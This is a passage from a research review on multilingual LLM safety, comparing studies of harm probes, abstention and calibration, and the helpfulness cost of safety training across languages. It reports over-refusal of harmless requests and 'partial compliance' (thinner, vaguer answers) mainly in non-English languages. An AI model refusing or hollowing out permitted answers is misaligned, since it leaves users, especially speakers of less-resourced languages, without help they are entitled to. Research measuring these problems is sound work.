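LoDNA reports that harmful requests score below harmless ones on average for Amharic in Llama and for both Amharic and Swahili in Qwen. This implies an AUC below 0.5, unless a few extreme scores distort the averages. However, Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance in the same languages and models. Both findings can be right only if the studies measured different directions, layers or requests.

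The choice of layer could explain part of the difference for Llama, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and LoDNA used layer 16. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, in eight higher-resource languages, and searched for internal features that predict whether a reply will be harmful. In English, the strongest were at layer 19 in Llama, 21 in Qwen and 40 in Gemma, so the same layer number can be a good place to look in one model and a poor one in another. For Qwen, however, the two studies used layers 15 and 16, which are so close that depth is unlikely to explain the difference.

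The source languages also differ, since one study pooled ten languages and the other used only English. But English alone is enough to produce a high AUC in Qwen. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on English activations from layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, using requests much like those of Aziz and colleagues, and found AUCs of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic.

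The method of calculating a direction also affects its angle more than its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer calculated two directions from the same English activations, one using the last token and the other using all the tokens in the request. The directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.3, yet both separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.9. So a low cosine similarity between directions from two languages is weak evidence that a model fails to recognise harm in one of the languages.

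The conflict most likely comes from the choice of prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. LoDNA translated only the harmful prompts. Its safe prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and collections of instructions for the other languages. Its safe and unsafe prompts therefore also differ in subject, length and style, and these differences vary by language.

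Suppose the first number in an activation reflects harm, the second reflects whatever else distinguishes unsafe from safe prompts in the English collections, and the third does the same for the Swahili collections. If the English difference is (2, 3, 0) and the Swahili difference is (2, 0, 3), harm is equally strong in both languages, but the retained component is 4/13, or 31%. If the Swahili difference were (2, −2, 3), the retained component would be −15%, although the harm signal would be just as strong.

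The same flaw may explain why literal and locally worded prompts gave almost identical directions within each language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. The researchers subtracted the same safe-prompt average from both, so anything unusual about the safe prompts affects both directions.

Some of the prompts in the harmful set are also fairly mild, such as a request for antidepressants and a question about suing a competitor for defamation. They contain less harm for a model to recognise than a request for malware does, so a weak signal is less surprising.

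Because of these problems, the negative values in LoDNA are poor evidence that models fail to recognise harm. But the problems don't show that models do recognise it, and the design Aziz and colleagues used has the opposite weakness.

### Recognising harm or recognising a topic

Aziz and colleagues compared overtly harmful requests, such as instructions to commit crimes, with everyday instructions. The two groups differ in subject as well as harm, so a score could separate them by detecting subjects such as weapons or drugs, without measuring what the user wants to do. Because every language had translations of the same requests, this shortcut would work in any language in which the model recognises a few alarming words.

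Their further tests do not rule this out. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy of about 90% (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests) when the harmful requests were written or edited by speakers of Indonesian languages. But the harmless requests were the same everyday instructions as before.

Balani and Panda tested this possibility with two comparisons. They first compared harmful requests with everyday instructions, and then compared safe and unsafe prompts from *XSTest*, where both kinds share alarming words. They trained each classifier only on English and applied it to nine other languages. The table shows the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B.

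| Language | Qwen, everyday | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, everyday | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With everyday instructions as the harmless examples, AUC was almost as high in Amharic as in English. With look-alikes, which are harmless requests on subjects similar to the dangerous ones, it fell nearly to chance in Amharic in both models. In Swahili and Telugu, the signal was much weaker but still real. A high AUC on everyday instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a dangerous request from a look-alike.

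Poor translation could explain some of the fall. Balani and Panda machine-translated the prompts, then checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the wording with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, but AUC fell at least four times as much for Telugu as for either of the others. This suggests that general translation quality is not the whole cause.

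However, the check would miss mistranslations that disappear when the prompt is translated back into English. If the system translated "kill a Python process" with a word for murder, translating it back could easily restore "kill". The Telugu prompt would no longer be clearly harmless, and a high harmfulness score would be reasonable. The second comparison also used different harmful requests from the first, so the look-alikes may not have caused the entire fall. The paper also wrongly describes the unsafe contrast prompts in *XSTest* as safe.

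Scores can reflect a request's topic rather than its harmfulness in English too. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, calculated directions in five models from overtly harmful requests and everyday instructions. Their AUC was at least 0.996 on a broad test, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject. A threshold chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. Training on such pairs restored the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the original direction did not capture.

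Likewise, an English direction might miss a distinction that the model makes in low-resource languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained classifiers on similarly worded harmful and harmless requests. AUCs were at least 0.85 for language groups down to the one that includes Swahili, but near chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

Models probably recognise more than alarming words in Swahili, although less reliably than in English. The evidence that they recognise harm itself in Amharic and Yoruba is weak.

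### Which explanation fits which model and language

Gemma-2-9B in Swahili best supports the threshold view. It still refused 86.2% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, and Aziz and colleagues' method raised its refusal of harmful requests to 96.7%. Across the six low-resource languages, 94% of Gemma's remaining failures occurred because the added classifier missed the harm. When the classifier flagged a harmful request, Gemma nearly always refused it. But Gemma also refused 14.4% of harmless requests in Amharic and 30.4% in Yoruba, which a threshold that is too high cannot explain.

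Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour in Swahili partly fits both the threshold and the transfer views. The model over-refused very little and kept about half of the distance between harmful and harmless requests. Local calibration helped, but the model still refused only 53.7% of harmful Swahili requests. In about two-fifths of the remaining failures, the classifier correctly flagged the request but the model still did not refuse.

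Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili fits the transfer view better. Its activations separate blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones almost perfectly, and look-alikes moderately well, but its refusals hardly reflect the difference. After recalibration, 71% of its remaining failures in Swahili were on requests the classifier had flagged. The model seems to have information about harm that safety training did not train it to use in Swahili, and a new threshold would not be enough to fix this.

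In Amharic, Qwen's behaviour looks more like a failure of comprehension or fluency. The recalibrated classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen did not refuse most of these, which made up 52.1% of all harmful requests. Many of its replies to them may have been unreadable. Native speakers who examined replies for LoDNA found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen's output, and the judge that Aziz and colleagues used would not have counted such text as a refusal. Llama may have a similar problem, since it refused harmful and harmless Amharic requests at almost the same rate, but nobody has tested its Amharic scores on look-alikes.

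Qwen fails differently in Yoruba. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful. The more likely cause is that Qwen cannot interpret the requests, because neither a shifted threshold nor a missing habit of refusal would produce so many refusals of everyday instructions.

For Belarusian, a milder version of the threshold or transfer problem is plausible, because the model still refused three-quarters of harmful requests and the harm signal remained close to the English one. For Tajik and Bashkir, the evidence does not yet separate poor transfer from poor comprehension. Ivanova did not test whether the model understood the requests, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. Asking the model to explain each request in English and measuring its scores on look-alikes written by native speakers would help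 distinguish the two.

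## Whether abstention follows the real risk of error across languages

A model that often misses harm in Yoruba could still be justifiably cautious about harmless Yoruba questions. If its caution is justified, it should abstain and hedge most in the languages and on the questions where it makes the most errors.

Lower accuracy, poorer calibration and more abstention are different findings, though researchers sometimes conflate them, and they bear differently on whether abstention follows the risk of error. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in English and 50% in Khmer. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model is cautious. If its average confidence in Khmer is still 78%, its calibration is also worse, because its confidence is far above its accuracy. How often it declines to answer has to be measured separately. If the model is less accurate in Khmer but equally confident,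 and answers just as many questions, it is not being cautious.

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Useful abstention also requires that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. AUC can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

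### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Confidence is least reliable when the questions differ from the training data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mix of similar questions and questions from other sources, such as news articles and trivia. The model abstained whenever the probability of its best answer fell below a threshold. To keep 80% of its answers right, it could answer only 48.2% of the questions. It could have answered 74.9% if it had always been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

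Training had adjusted the model's probabilities only on familiar questions, so the model had not learned to lower them for unfamiliar ones. This made it overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and it abstained on them too rarely compared with familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues improved on this with a second model that predicted errors from the lengths of the passage and the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 53.7% when they trained the second model on familiar questions alone, and to 56.1% when they added questions from one other source. That source was never the one used in the test, so training on some unfamiliar data helped with other unfamiliar data.

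A low-resource language is a milder kind of distribution shift, because a multilingual model has usually seen some text in it. The model's confidence may therefore fall along with its accuracy, but it may not fall far enough to match the higher risk of error.

### When abstaining lowers accuracy

A threshold that works on average can fail for one group of users, as Jones and colleagues found with their image and text classifiers. They explain this through the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model gives the right answers with margins of at least τ and the wrong answers with margins of −τ or below, and withholds the rest. The accuracy of the answers it gives is therefore

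P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in English and on −0.25 in Khmer.

| Threshold | English answered (%) | English accuracy (%) | Khmer answered (%) | Khmer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 91 | 63 | 36 |
| 1 | 52 | 96 | 33 | 32 |

The model's Khmer answers get less accurate as the threshold rises, even though it appears more cautious in Khmer, abstaining more often than in English. At a threshold of 1, it answers about 33 of every 100 Khmer questions and gets about 23 of those wrong.

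The two languages diverge because of their accuracy at full coverage, when the model answers everything. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and similar symmetric shapes, abstaining raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below. If the Khmer curve were centred on +0.25, abstaining would raise Khmer accuracy from 60% to 68%, but the gap with English would still widen from 24 points to 27.

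The 50% line depends on assuming symmetry. On a four-option exam, a well-calibrated model with 40% accuracy would still gain from abstaining, because its confident answers would be right more often than its doubtful ones.

### An early multilingual test

Feng and colleagues tested methods of abstaining in eight high-resource languages and seven low-resource ones, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. They scored each method by abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining:

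(right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all questions.

A model that would get 40 of 100 questions right has an abstain accuracy of 75% if it answers 30 of those 40 and abstains on 45 of the other 60. It would score 60% by abstaining on every question. A model that is usually wrong in a language can therefore score well by always abstaining, so a high score does not by itself show good judgement.

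Methods developed for English did worse in the low-resource languages. One method is to ask the model whether it needs more information. With Aya-13B, a multilingual model, this method scored 61.5% on common-sense questions in high-resource languages and 41.0% in low-resource ones, the largest gap. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In low-resource languages, Aya gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

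In Feng and colleagues' own method, the model answers a question, then writes three one-paragraph reviews of its answer, each in a language close to the question's in geography, ancestry or structure. It then uses the reviews to judge whether the answer is true, and abstains if it judges the answer false. The reviews can draw on knowledge that the model expresses in one language but not another. Abstention was most accurate when the reviews conflicted.

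The largest relative gain in low-resource languages was 9.2% over the best earlier method, as GPT-4's abstain accuracy on exam questions rose from 62.1% to 67.8%. This was still well below the 78.5% it scored in high-resource languages with the new method.

Later methods also compare languages. *CausalAbstain* adds a vote across languages on whether to use the feedback. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses agreement between a model's answers in several languages as a measure of confidence, which improved accuracy over the baseline by 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English. Large relative gains are easier from a low starting point, but the Bengali result suggests the model had useful information about its own errors that its ordinary answers did not reflect.

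### Confidence falls, but less than accuracy

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of when to pass questions from small models to large ones, notes that researchers had found worse calibration in low-resource languages by 2022. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, extended this finding to eight families of chat-era models, using a translated four-option exam in 15 languages. The table shows their results for a version of Aya. Because Aya was overconfident in every language, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average confidence.

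| Language | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Implied confidence (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.4 | 20.7 | 78 | 0.75 |
| French | 53.4 | 23.8 | 77 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 42.3 | 30.2 | 73 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 31.3 | 32.0 | 63 | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 26.4 | 30.1 | 57 | 0.61 |

From English to Swahili, accuracy fell by 26 points and confidence by only about 15. In Yoruba, Aya did barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was still above 50%. Its confidence also poorly predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUC not far above chance.

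Llama 3's results show that calibration error alone can mislead. Its calibration error was 8.2% in Yoruba and 13.9% in French, so it seems better calibrated in Yoruba. But it got only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions right, and its AUC was 0.58, against 0.71 in French. Its confidence in Yoruba was suitably low overall but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, which would be a form of caution. However, its large calibration errors in languages such as Arabic and Chinese are hard to reconcile with its Brier scores, which are based on the same kind of confidence, so the size of this underconfidence is doubtful.

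Some of the missing information may exist inside the models. For most languages other than English, Zhou and colleagues got better-calibrated probabilities from a layer shortly before the last than from the last layer. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. The models were much less accurate on factual questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the drop in the detectors' performance was often several times smaller. However, a detector trained only on English did poorly in other languages and needed examples in the language concerned. A model's activations can therefore contain a signal of its uncertainty in Bengali even if the model states wrong answers as readily as right ones.

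### What a fixed threshold does in other languages

More recent evidence comes from decision models, which are language models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Other software accepts the choice if its probability passes a threshold. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil, while confidence fell by 3.9 and 5.0.

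Du and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that 95% of the English answers it accepted were right. At that threshold, the models accepted 85% of their English answers. In Tamil, they accepted 80% of their answers, and only 90% of those were right. Keeping the error rate at 5% in Tamil would have meant accepting 60%. The models' lower confidence in Tamil therefore raised abstention by 5 percentage points, when matching the English error rate required a rise of about 25.

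Models differed widely around the Tamil average. The eight built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, and the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The Qwen3.8 group also became much more overconfident than the group built on Google's Gemma 4, so the models with the most reason to be cautious fell further short of the caution they needed.

The mismatch also appeared on content-safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English but confidence fell by only 1.3. In Swahili, the models' overconfidence on these tasks grew by 11.6 points. A model that misjudges harm more often but stays almost as confident has little basis for refusing out of caution.

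A confidence threshold can also withhold too many correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to decision services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the Swahili and Javanese requests would have gone to a person. Across all requests, 59% of gpt-6-luna's answers met the threshold in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

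Part of this difference is sensible, because the services were generally less accurate outside English. But among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version still passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points depending on the service. Even when Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate in all of them, Microsoft's service could handle 81% of English requests but only 63% in the average other language.

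These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. If confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in a language, a model using one threshold can give more wrong answers in that language and also withhold more right ones. In Tamil, AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.853.

Yao and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for something like principled caution. Translating each request into English cut the gap on correctly answered requests from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. Abstention fell when the same content became easier to read, as the justified-caution view predicts. But the abstentions came from a rule the researchers applied to the probabilities, not from refusals by the models. In a smaller set of 7,650 requests, gpt-6-luna refused only 42.

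### How often models decline by themselves

Errors become more common as training data gets scarcer. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) measured how often answers contradicted or went beyond a text the model was given. These errors were more common in lower-resource European languages and most common in Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one.

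There is less evidence on whether models decline more often to compensate. *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual collection of facts, includes a test of 2,000 facts divided into three tiers by language. GPT-4o refused 2.1% of questions in the first tier, 2.8% in the second and 3.5% in the third, and a Qwen model's rate rose from 1.9% to 3.2%. The direction fits caution, but the rise is small. *FactNet* also builds its questions from English names and labels, so the test covers facts associated with less-resourced languages rather than requests written in them.

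*More Capable, Less Faithful* compared requests in only three languages: English, French and Greek. Half of its prompts only told the model to solve a maths problem, and the other half also said it could call the problem unsolvable. When only told to solve the problem, two Qwen models solved fewer problems in Greek than in English, but they recognised more unsolvable problems and wrongly rejected fewer solvable ones. When told they could call the problem unsolvable, the same two models and Gemma-4-31B rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

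That second result could reflect caution, because the models were generally less likely to solve those problems in the other two languages. The study counts every rejection of a solvable problem as a mistake, even when the model would have got the problem wrong. But a model that called a problem unsolvable because it could not solve it would still be giving the wrong reason.

How often a model admits that it cannot answer depends heavily on whether the prompt invites it to, and far less on the language. The researchers compared each model's written verdict on unsolvable problems with a signal of solvability in its activations. When the prompt included this invitation, agreement between the two rose from 27% to 76% in English and from 29% to 79% in Greek for Gemma.

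### Hedging follows local habits

If hedging tracked the risk of error, a model with similar accuracy in two languages would hedge about equally in both. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this by giving models exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and telling them to include a phrase that expressed their certainty. GPT-4o was 77.1% accurate in Japanese and 75.8% accurate in Mandarin, but 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, such as "I think", while 80% of its Mandarin phrases expressed near-total certainty.

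Both results match how speakers of these languages tend to write. The prompts may have strengthened the effect, since they contained sample phrases from native speakers. Confident wording was less reliable outside English. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

More hedging did not necessarily protect users either. Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart, probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less of a warning.

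Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found similar differences in interpretation, with Hindi and Italian speakers taking phrases meant to express very low certainty as more confident than English, French or German speakers did. The researchers also tested 23 open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options were the best-calibrated measure of confidence, and the percentages the models stated were the worst. Calibration was generally best in English, and language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Poorer calibration is therefore a separate problem from lower accuracy, even in languages with plenty of data.

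Models may learn their hedging habits from the style of their training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared small models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese, all without chat training, on familiar subjects and on unfamiliar or invented ones. None hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar subjects. One Japanese model, trained on Wikipedia, expressed no doubt in 300 samples, even about events that could not have happened. Encyclopedia articles rarely hedge, and the model had learned their style. If most of the text in a low-resource language comes from a few such sources, a model's hedging in that language may reflect their style more than its own risk of error.

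These studies of hedging cover no languages that are low-resource in the usual sense. The closest evidence is that Aya states the same confidence for almost every question in languages such as Tamil and Nepali, rather than hedging where the risk of error is greatest.

### The missing test

No published study appears to link refusals of harmless requests in low-resource languages to measured uncertainty on the same prompts. Garg and colleagues did not measure how uncertain their models were about the harmless prompts they refused. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report an entropy for each prompt that measures how much the labels on the responses varied between models and languages, so a prompt can have high entropy even if every model was sure of its response.

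*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes closer. It reports that models given the same prompts ten times switched between safe and unsafe responses more often in low-resource languages. But this measures how consistently safe the responses are, rather than uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Yao and colleagues had both refusals and probabilities for harmless requests in 51 languages, but refusals were rare and the calibration analysis excluded them.

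Studies of models' internals leave open whether uncertainty could trigger a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge and those due to harm share a main direction in a model's activations and separate mostly in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions for harm, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions.

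By contrast, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that teaching Qwen3-4B to abstain when it lacked knowledge changed its weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to safety refusal (cosine similarity −0.03). The trained model refused none of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The findings can all be true, because abstention and safety refusal can share a final step even if the cause of one doesn't trigger the other.

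A direct test would start with several hundred harmless questions that have checkable answers, in English and in a language such as Kannada. Native speakers should write or translate them. Du and colleagues found that accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English when people translated the questions, but only 0.6 points lower when a language model did, so machine-translated questions could hide much of the difficulty.

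Researchers would ask the model each question normally many times, and have native speakers separate refusals from deflections and note any reason the model gave. They would then make the model answer every question, for example by starting its reply for it, and record how often it was right and how much its answers varied. The variation measures the model's uncertainty, and the forced answers show whether it would have been wrong on the questions it refused.

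The table shows why overall refusal rates cannot establish whether abstention follows the real risk of error. Its figures are based on the assumption that the model is uncertain about 5% of the questions in English and 45% in Kannada.

| Cause of refusals | Language | Refused when uncertain (%) | Refused when certain (%) | Refused overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about error | English | 20 | 1 | 2.0 |
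| Caution about error | Kannada | 20 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Something else | English | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Something else | Kannada | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Both causes produce the same overall refusal rates, which are close to those Garg and colleagues found in English and Kannada. If caution explains the extra refusals in Kannada, the difference between the languages should disappear when researchers compare questions on which the model is equally uncertain. If Kannada questions still draw more refusals at the same level of uncertainty, or if the model would answer the refused questions correctly as often as the rest, the refusals have another cause.

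Even a strong link between abstention and the risk of error would not show that the model is being cautious, since a model that misreads a question may become uncertain and also refuse for no good reason. Repeating the refused questions with an English translation attached would only partly help, because it would remove both the misreading and the uncertainty. The model's stated reasons for refusing would then be the best remaining evidence.

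## Whether safety training itself causes the loss of helpfulness

A vague answer to a harmless question in Thai could come from safety training or from weak Thai. Tests of a finished model can't separate the two, because its answers reflect both. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tried to separate them by comparing each model with a version of itself that lacks its safety behaviour. If a model's Thai is weak, both versions should share the weakness, so any consistent difference between their answers should come from safety training.

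### Comparing each model with itself

The comparison covered four open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each received 100 prompts from each of three collections of harmless requests that look risky (XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard). OR-Bench-Hard contains the requests closest to the line between harmless and harmful. GPT-4o translated all 300 prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 including the English originals.

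Both versions of a model answered each prompt, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it read first. Its instructions were to prefer the answer that covered more of the request and not to reward refusals or moralising.

The Safety Cost in language L is the chance that the version without safety behaviour gives the more helpful answer:

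Cost(L) = P(version without safety behaviour is more helpful | L).

The marginal cost is the difference from English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English).

Gemma's cost was 38.6% in Thai and 17.5% in English, for example, so its marginal cost in Thai was 21.1 points.

A cost of 50% means neither version was more helpful overall. Gemma's cost was below that even in Thai, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. This doesn't prove that safety training made Gemma more helpful, because removing safety behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. The marginal cost is easier to interpret, provided any damage is about the same in every language.

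### Extra cost by model family

The table gives each model's Safety Cost, averaged over the three prompt collections. It includes French and Ukrainian, which Yoon and colleagues tested in addition to the six main languages. The Qwen3 figures appear to be from runs where the model reasons before it answers.

| Language | Llama 3.3 (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Gemma 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
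| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 47.5 |
| French | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 41.4 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| Ukrainian | 56.1 | 41.2 | 44.7 | 30.0 |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 lost more helpfulness in every other language than they did in English. Over the five main non-English languages, the extra loss averaged 19.3 points for Gemma and 10.9 for Qwen2.5, but only 0.6 for Llama. With 300 prompts per language, differences of a few points could be chance, and most of Llama's are that small. Qwen3 lost more helpfulness than in English in some languages and less in others.

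Yoon and colleagues report that the gap from English in lost helpfulness is generally larger in languages with less data. However, they averaged the sizes of the gaps without their signs, so a language where the loss was 10 points smaller than in English counts the same as one where it was 10 points larger. With the signs kept, only Gemma and Qwen2.5 roughly follow the expected order, and outside English both lost the least helpfulness in French and Chinese. Llama lost the most in French, a language with plenty of data that Meta officially supports.

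### Weaker protection and greater cost

A higher cost might be acceptable if it bought more safety. To check this, Yoon and colleagues gave both versions harmful requests from MultiJail and measured how much less often the safety-trained version gave unsafe answers:

Safety Gain(L) = unsafe rate without safety behaviour − unsafe rate with it.

For Llama, the gain was 22.5 points in English (30.5 − 7.9) and 18.4 points in Arabic (33.7 − 15.2), after rounding. Arabic speakers therefore got less protection from Llama's safety training and lost more helpfulness (54.7% against 50.1%). Yoon and colleagues call this a "double penalty". Stricter safety behaviour alone can't explain it, because when both kinds of error rise together, the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones less well.

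They place most non-English languages in this group, but their tables support this for only about half of the 20 model-language pairs. The differences in protection are also often tiny. The next table shows how often the safety-trained versions gave unsafe answers.

| Language | Llama 3.3 (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Gemma 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Chinese | 12.7 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
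| Vietnamese | 16.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Arabic | 15.2 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Korean | 12.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Thai | 8.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The percentages imply a test of 315 requests, so Gemma's rise from 5.4% in English to 8.3% in Arabic amounts to nine requests. Llama gave clearly more unsafe answers in Vietnamese and Arabic than in English, but its extra loss of helpfulness in those languages was small. Gemma and Qwen2.5 had a large extra loss of helpfulness but were about equally safe in all six languages. The extra unsafe answers and the extra loss of helpfulness therefore occurred mostly in different models, and Llama in Arabic is the best example of both.

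Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's small loss of helpfulness outside English to its safety behaviour often failing to activate there, but only the Korean results fit this explanation at all well. Qwen3 gave about as few unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai as in English, and fewer in Chinese. It refused 17% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts in English, but 10% in Thai and 9% in Korean. In Thai, the lower refusal rate is an improvement rather than a failure, because Qwen3 did not give more unsafe answers there. The pattern may not extend to other languages, since Garg and colleagues found that the same model refused more harmless prompts in all five Indic languages they tested than in English.

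### Refusals and thinner answers

Refusals account for much of the extra loss of helpfulness on the hardest prompts. Gemma refused 22% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in English and between 33% and 53% in the other five main languages. The version without safety behaviour refused none of them in any language.

On the other two collections, the loss of helpfulness rose much more than refusals did. The table shows the average rise from English to those five languages, calculated from the published results.

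| Model | Prompts | Rise in refusals (points) | Rise in Safety Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | *XSTest* | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 3 | OR-Bench | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 | OR-Bench-Hard | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | *XSTest* | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | OR-Bench | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | OR-Bench-Hard | 11.4 | 14.2 |

An extra refusal can turn at most one comparison from a win for the safety-trained version into a loss, so extra refusals can explain at most about half of the extra drop in helpfulness for either model. The rest must come from prompts that both versions answered.

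To find out what was wrong with those answers, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons whenever neither version refused. The most common reasons were that one answer had more practical detail or covered more of the subject, followed by accuracy and clarity. The mix was similar for all models and languages. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training predictably makes answers thinner.

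A less detailed answer can be a hidden form of caution. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, defines "partial compliance" as general information that a user cannot act on, given without any refusal wording. For example, a model asked in English how to store pesticides safely at home might list the right containers, temperatures and distances from food, but when asked the same question in Korean, it might only advise keeping them somewhere secure. A test that counts refusals would record both answers as normal, and the Korean user could not tell that anything was missing.

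But a less detailed answer is not always a more cautious one. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the user asks how to test security cameras. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 lists ten steps and the other version lists fourteen, so the judge slightly prefers the longer list. The steps found only in that list include testing the camera's movement, testing linked alarms and keeping a record of the results. None of these is risky, so caution probably doesn't explain why they were left out. The labels show why one answer beat another, but not whether the missing details were sensitive.

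Researchers could test for hidden caution by having native speakers list the details a full answer needs and mark those that might look dangerous. If a model is being cautious, the details it leaves out should mostly be marked ones, and it should leave out more of them in Korean than in English. If it leaves out marked and unmarked details equally often, its answers are just less thorough.

### Is the comparison fair to every language?

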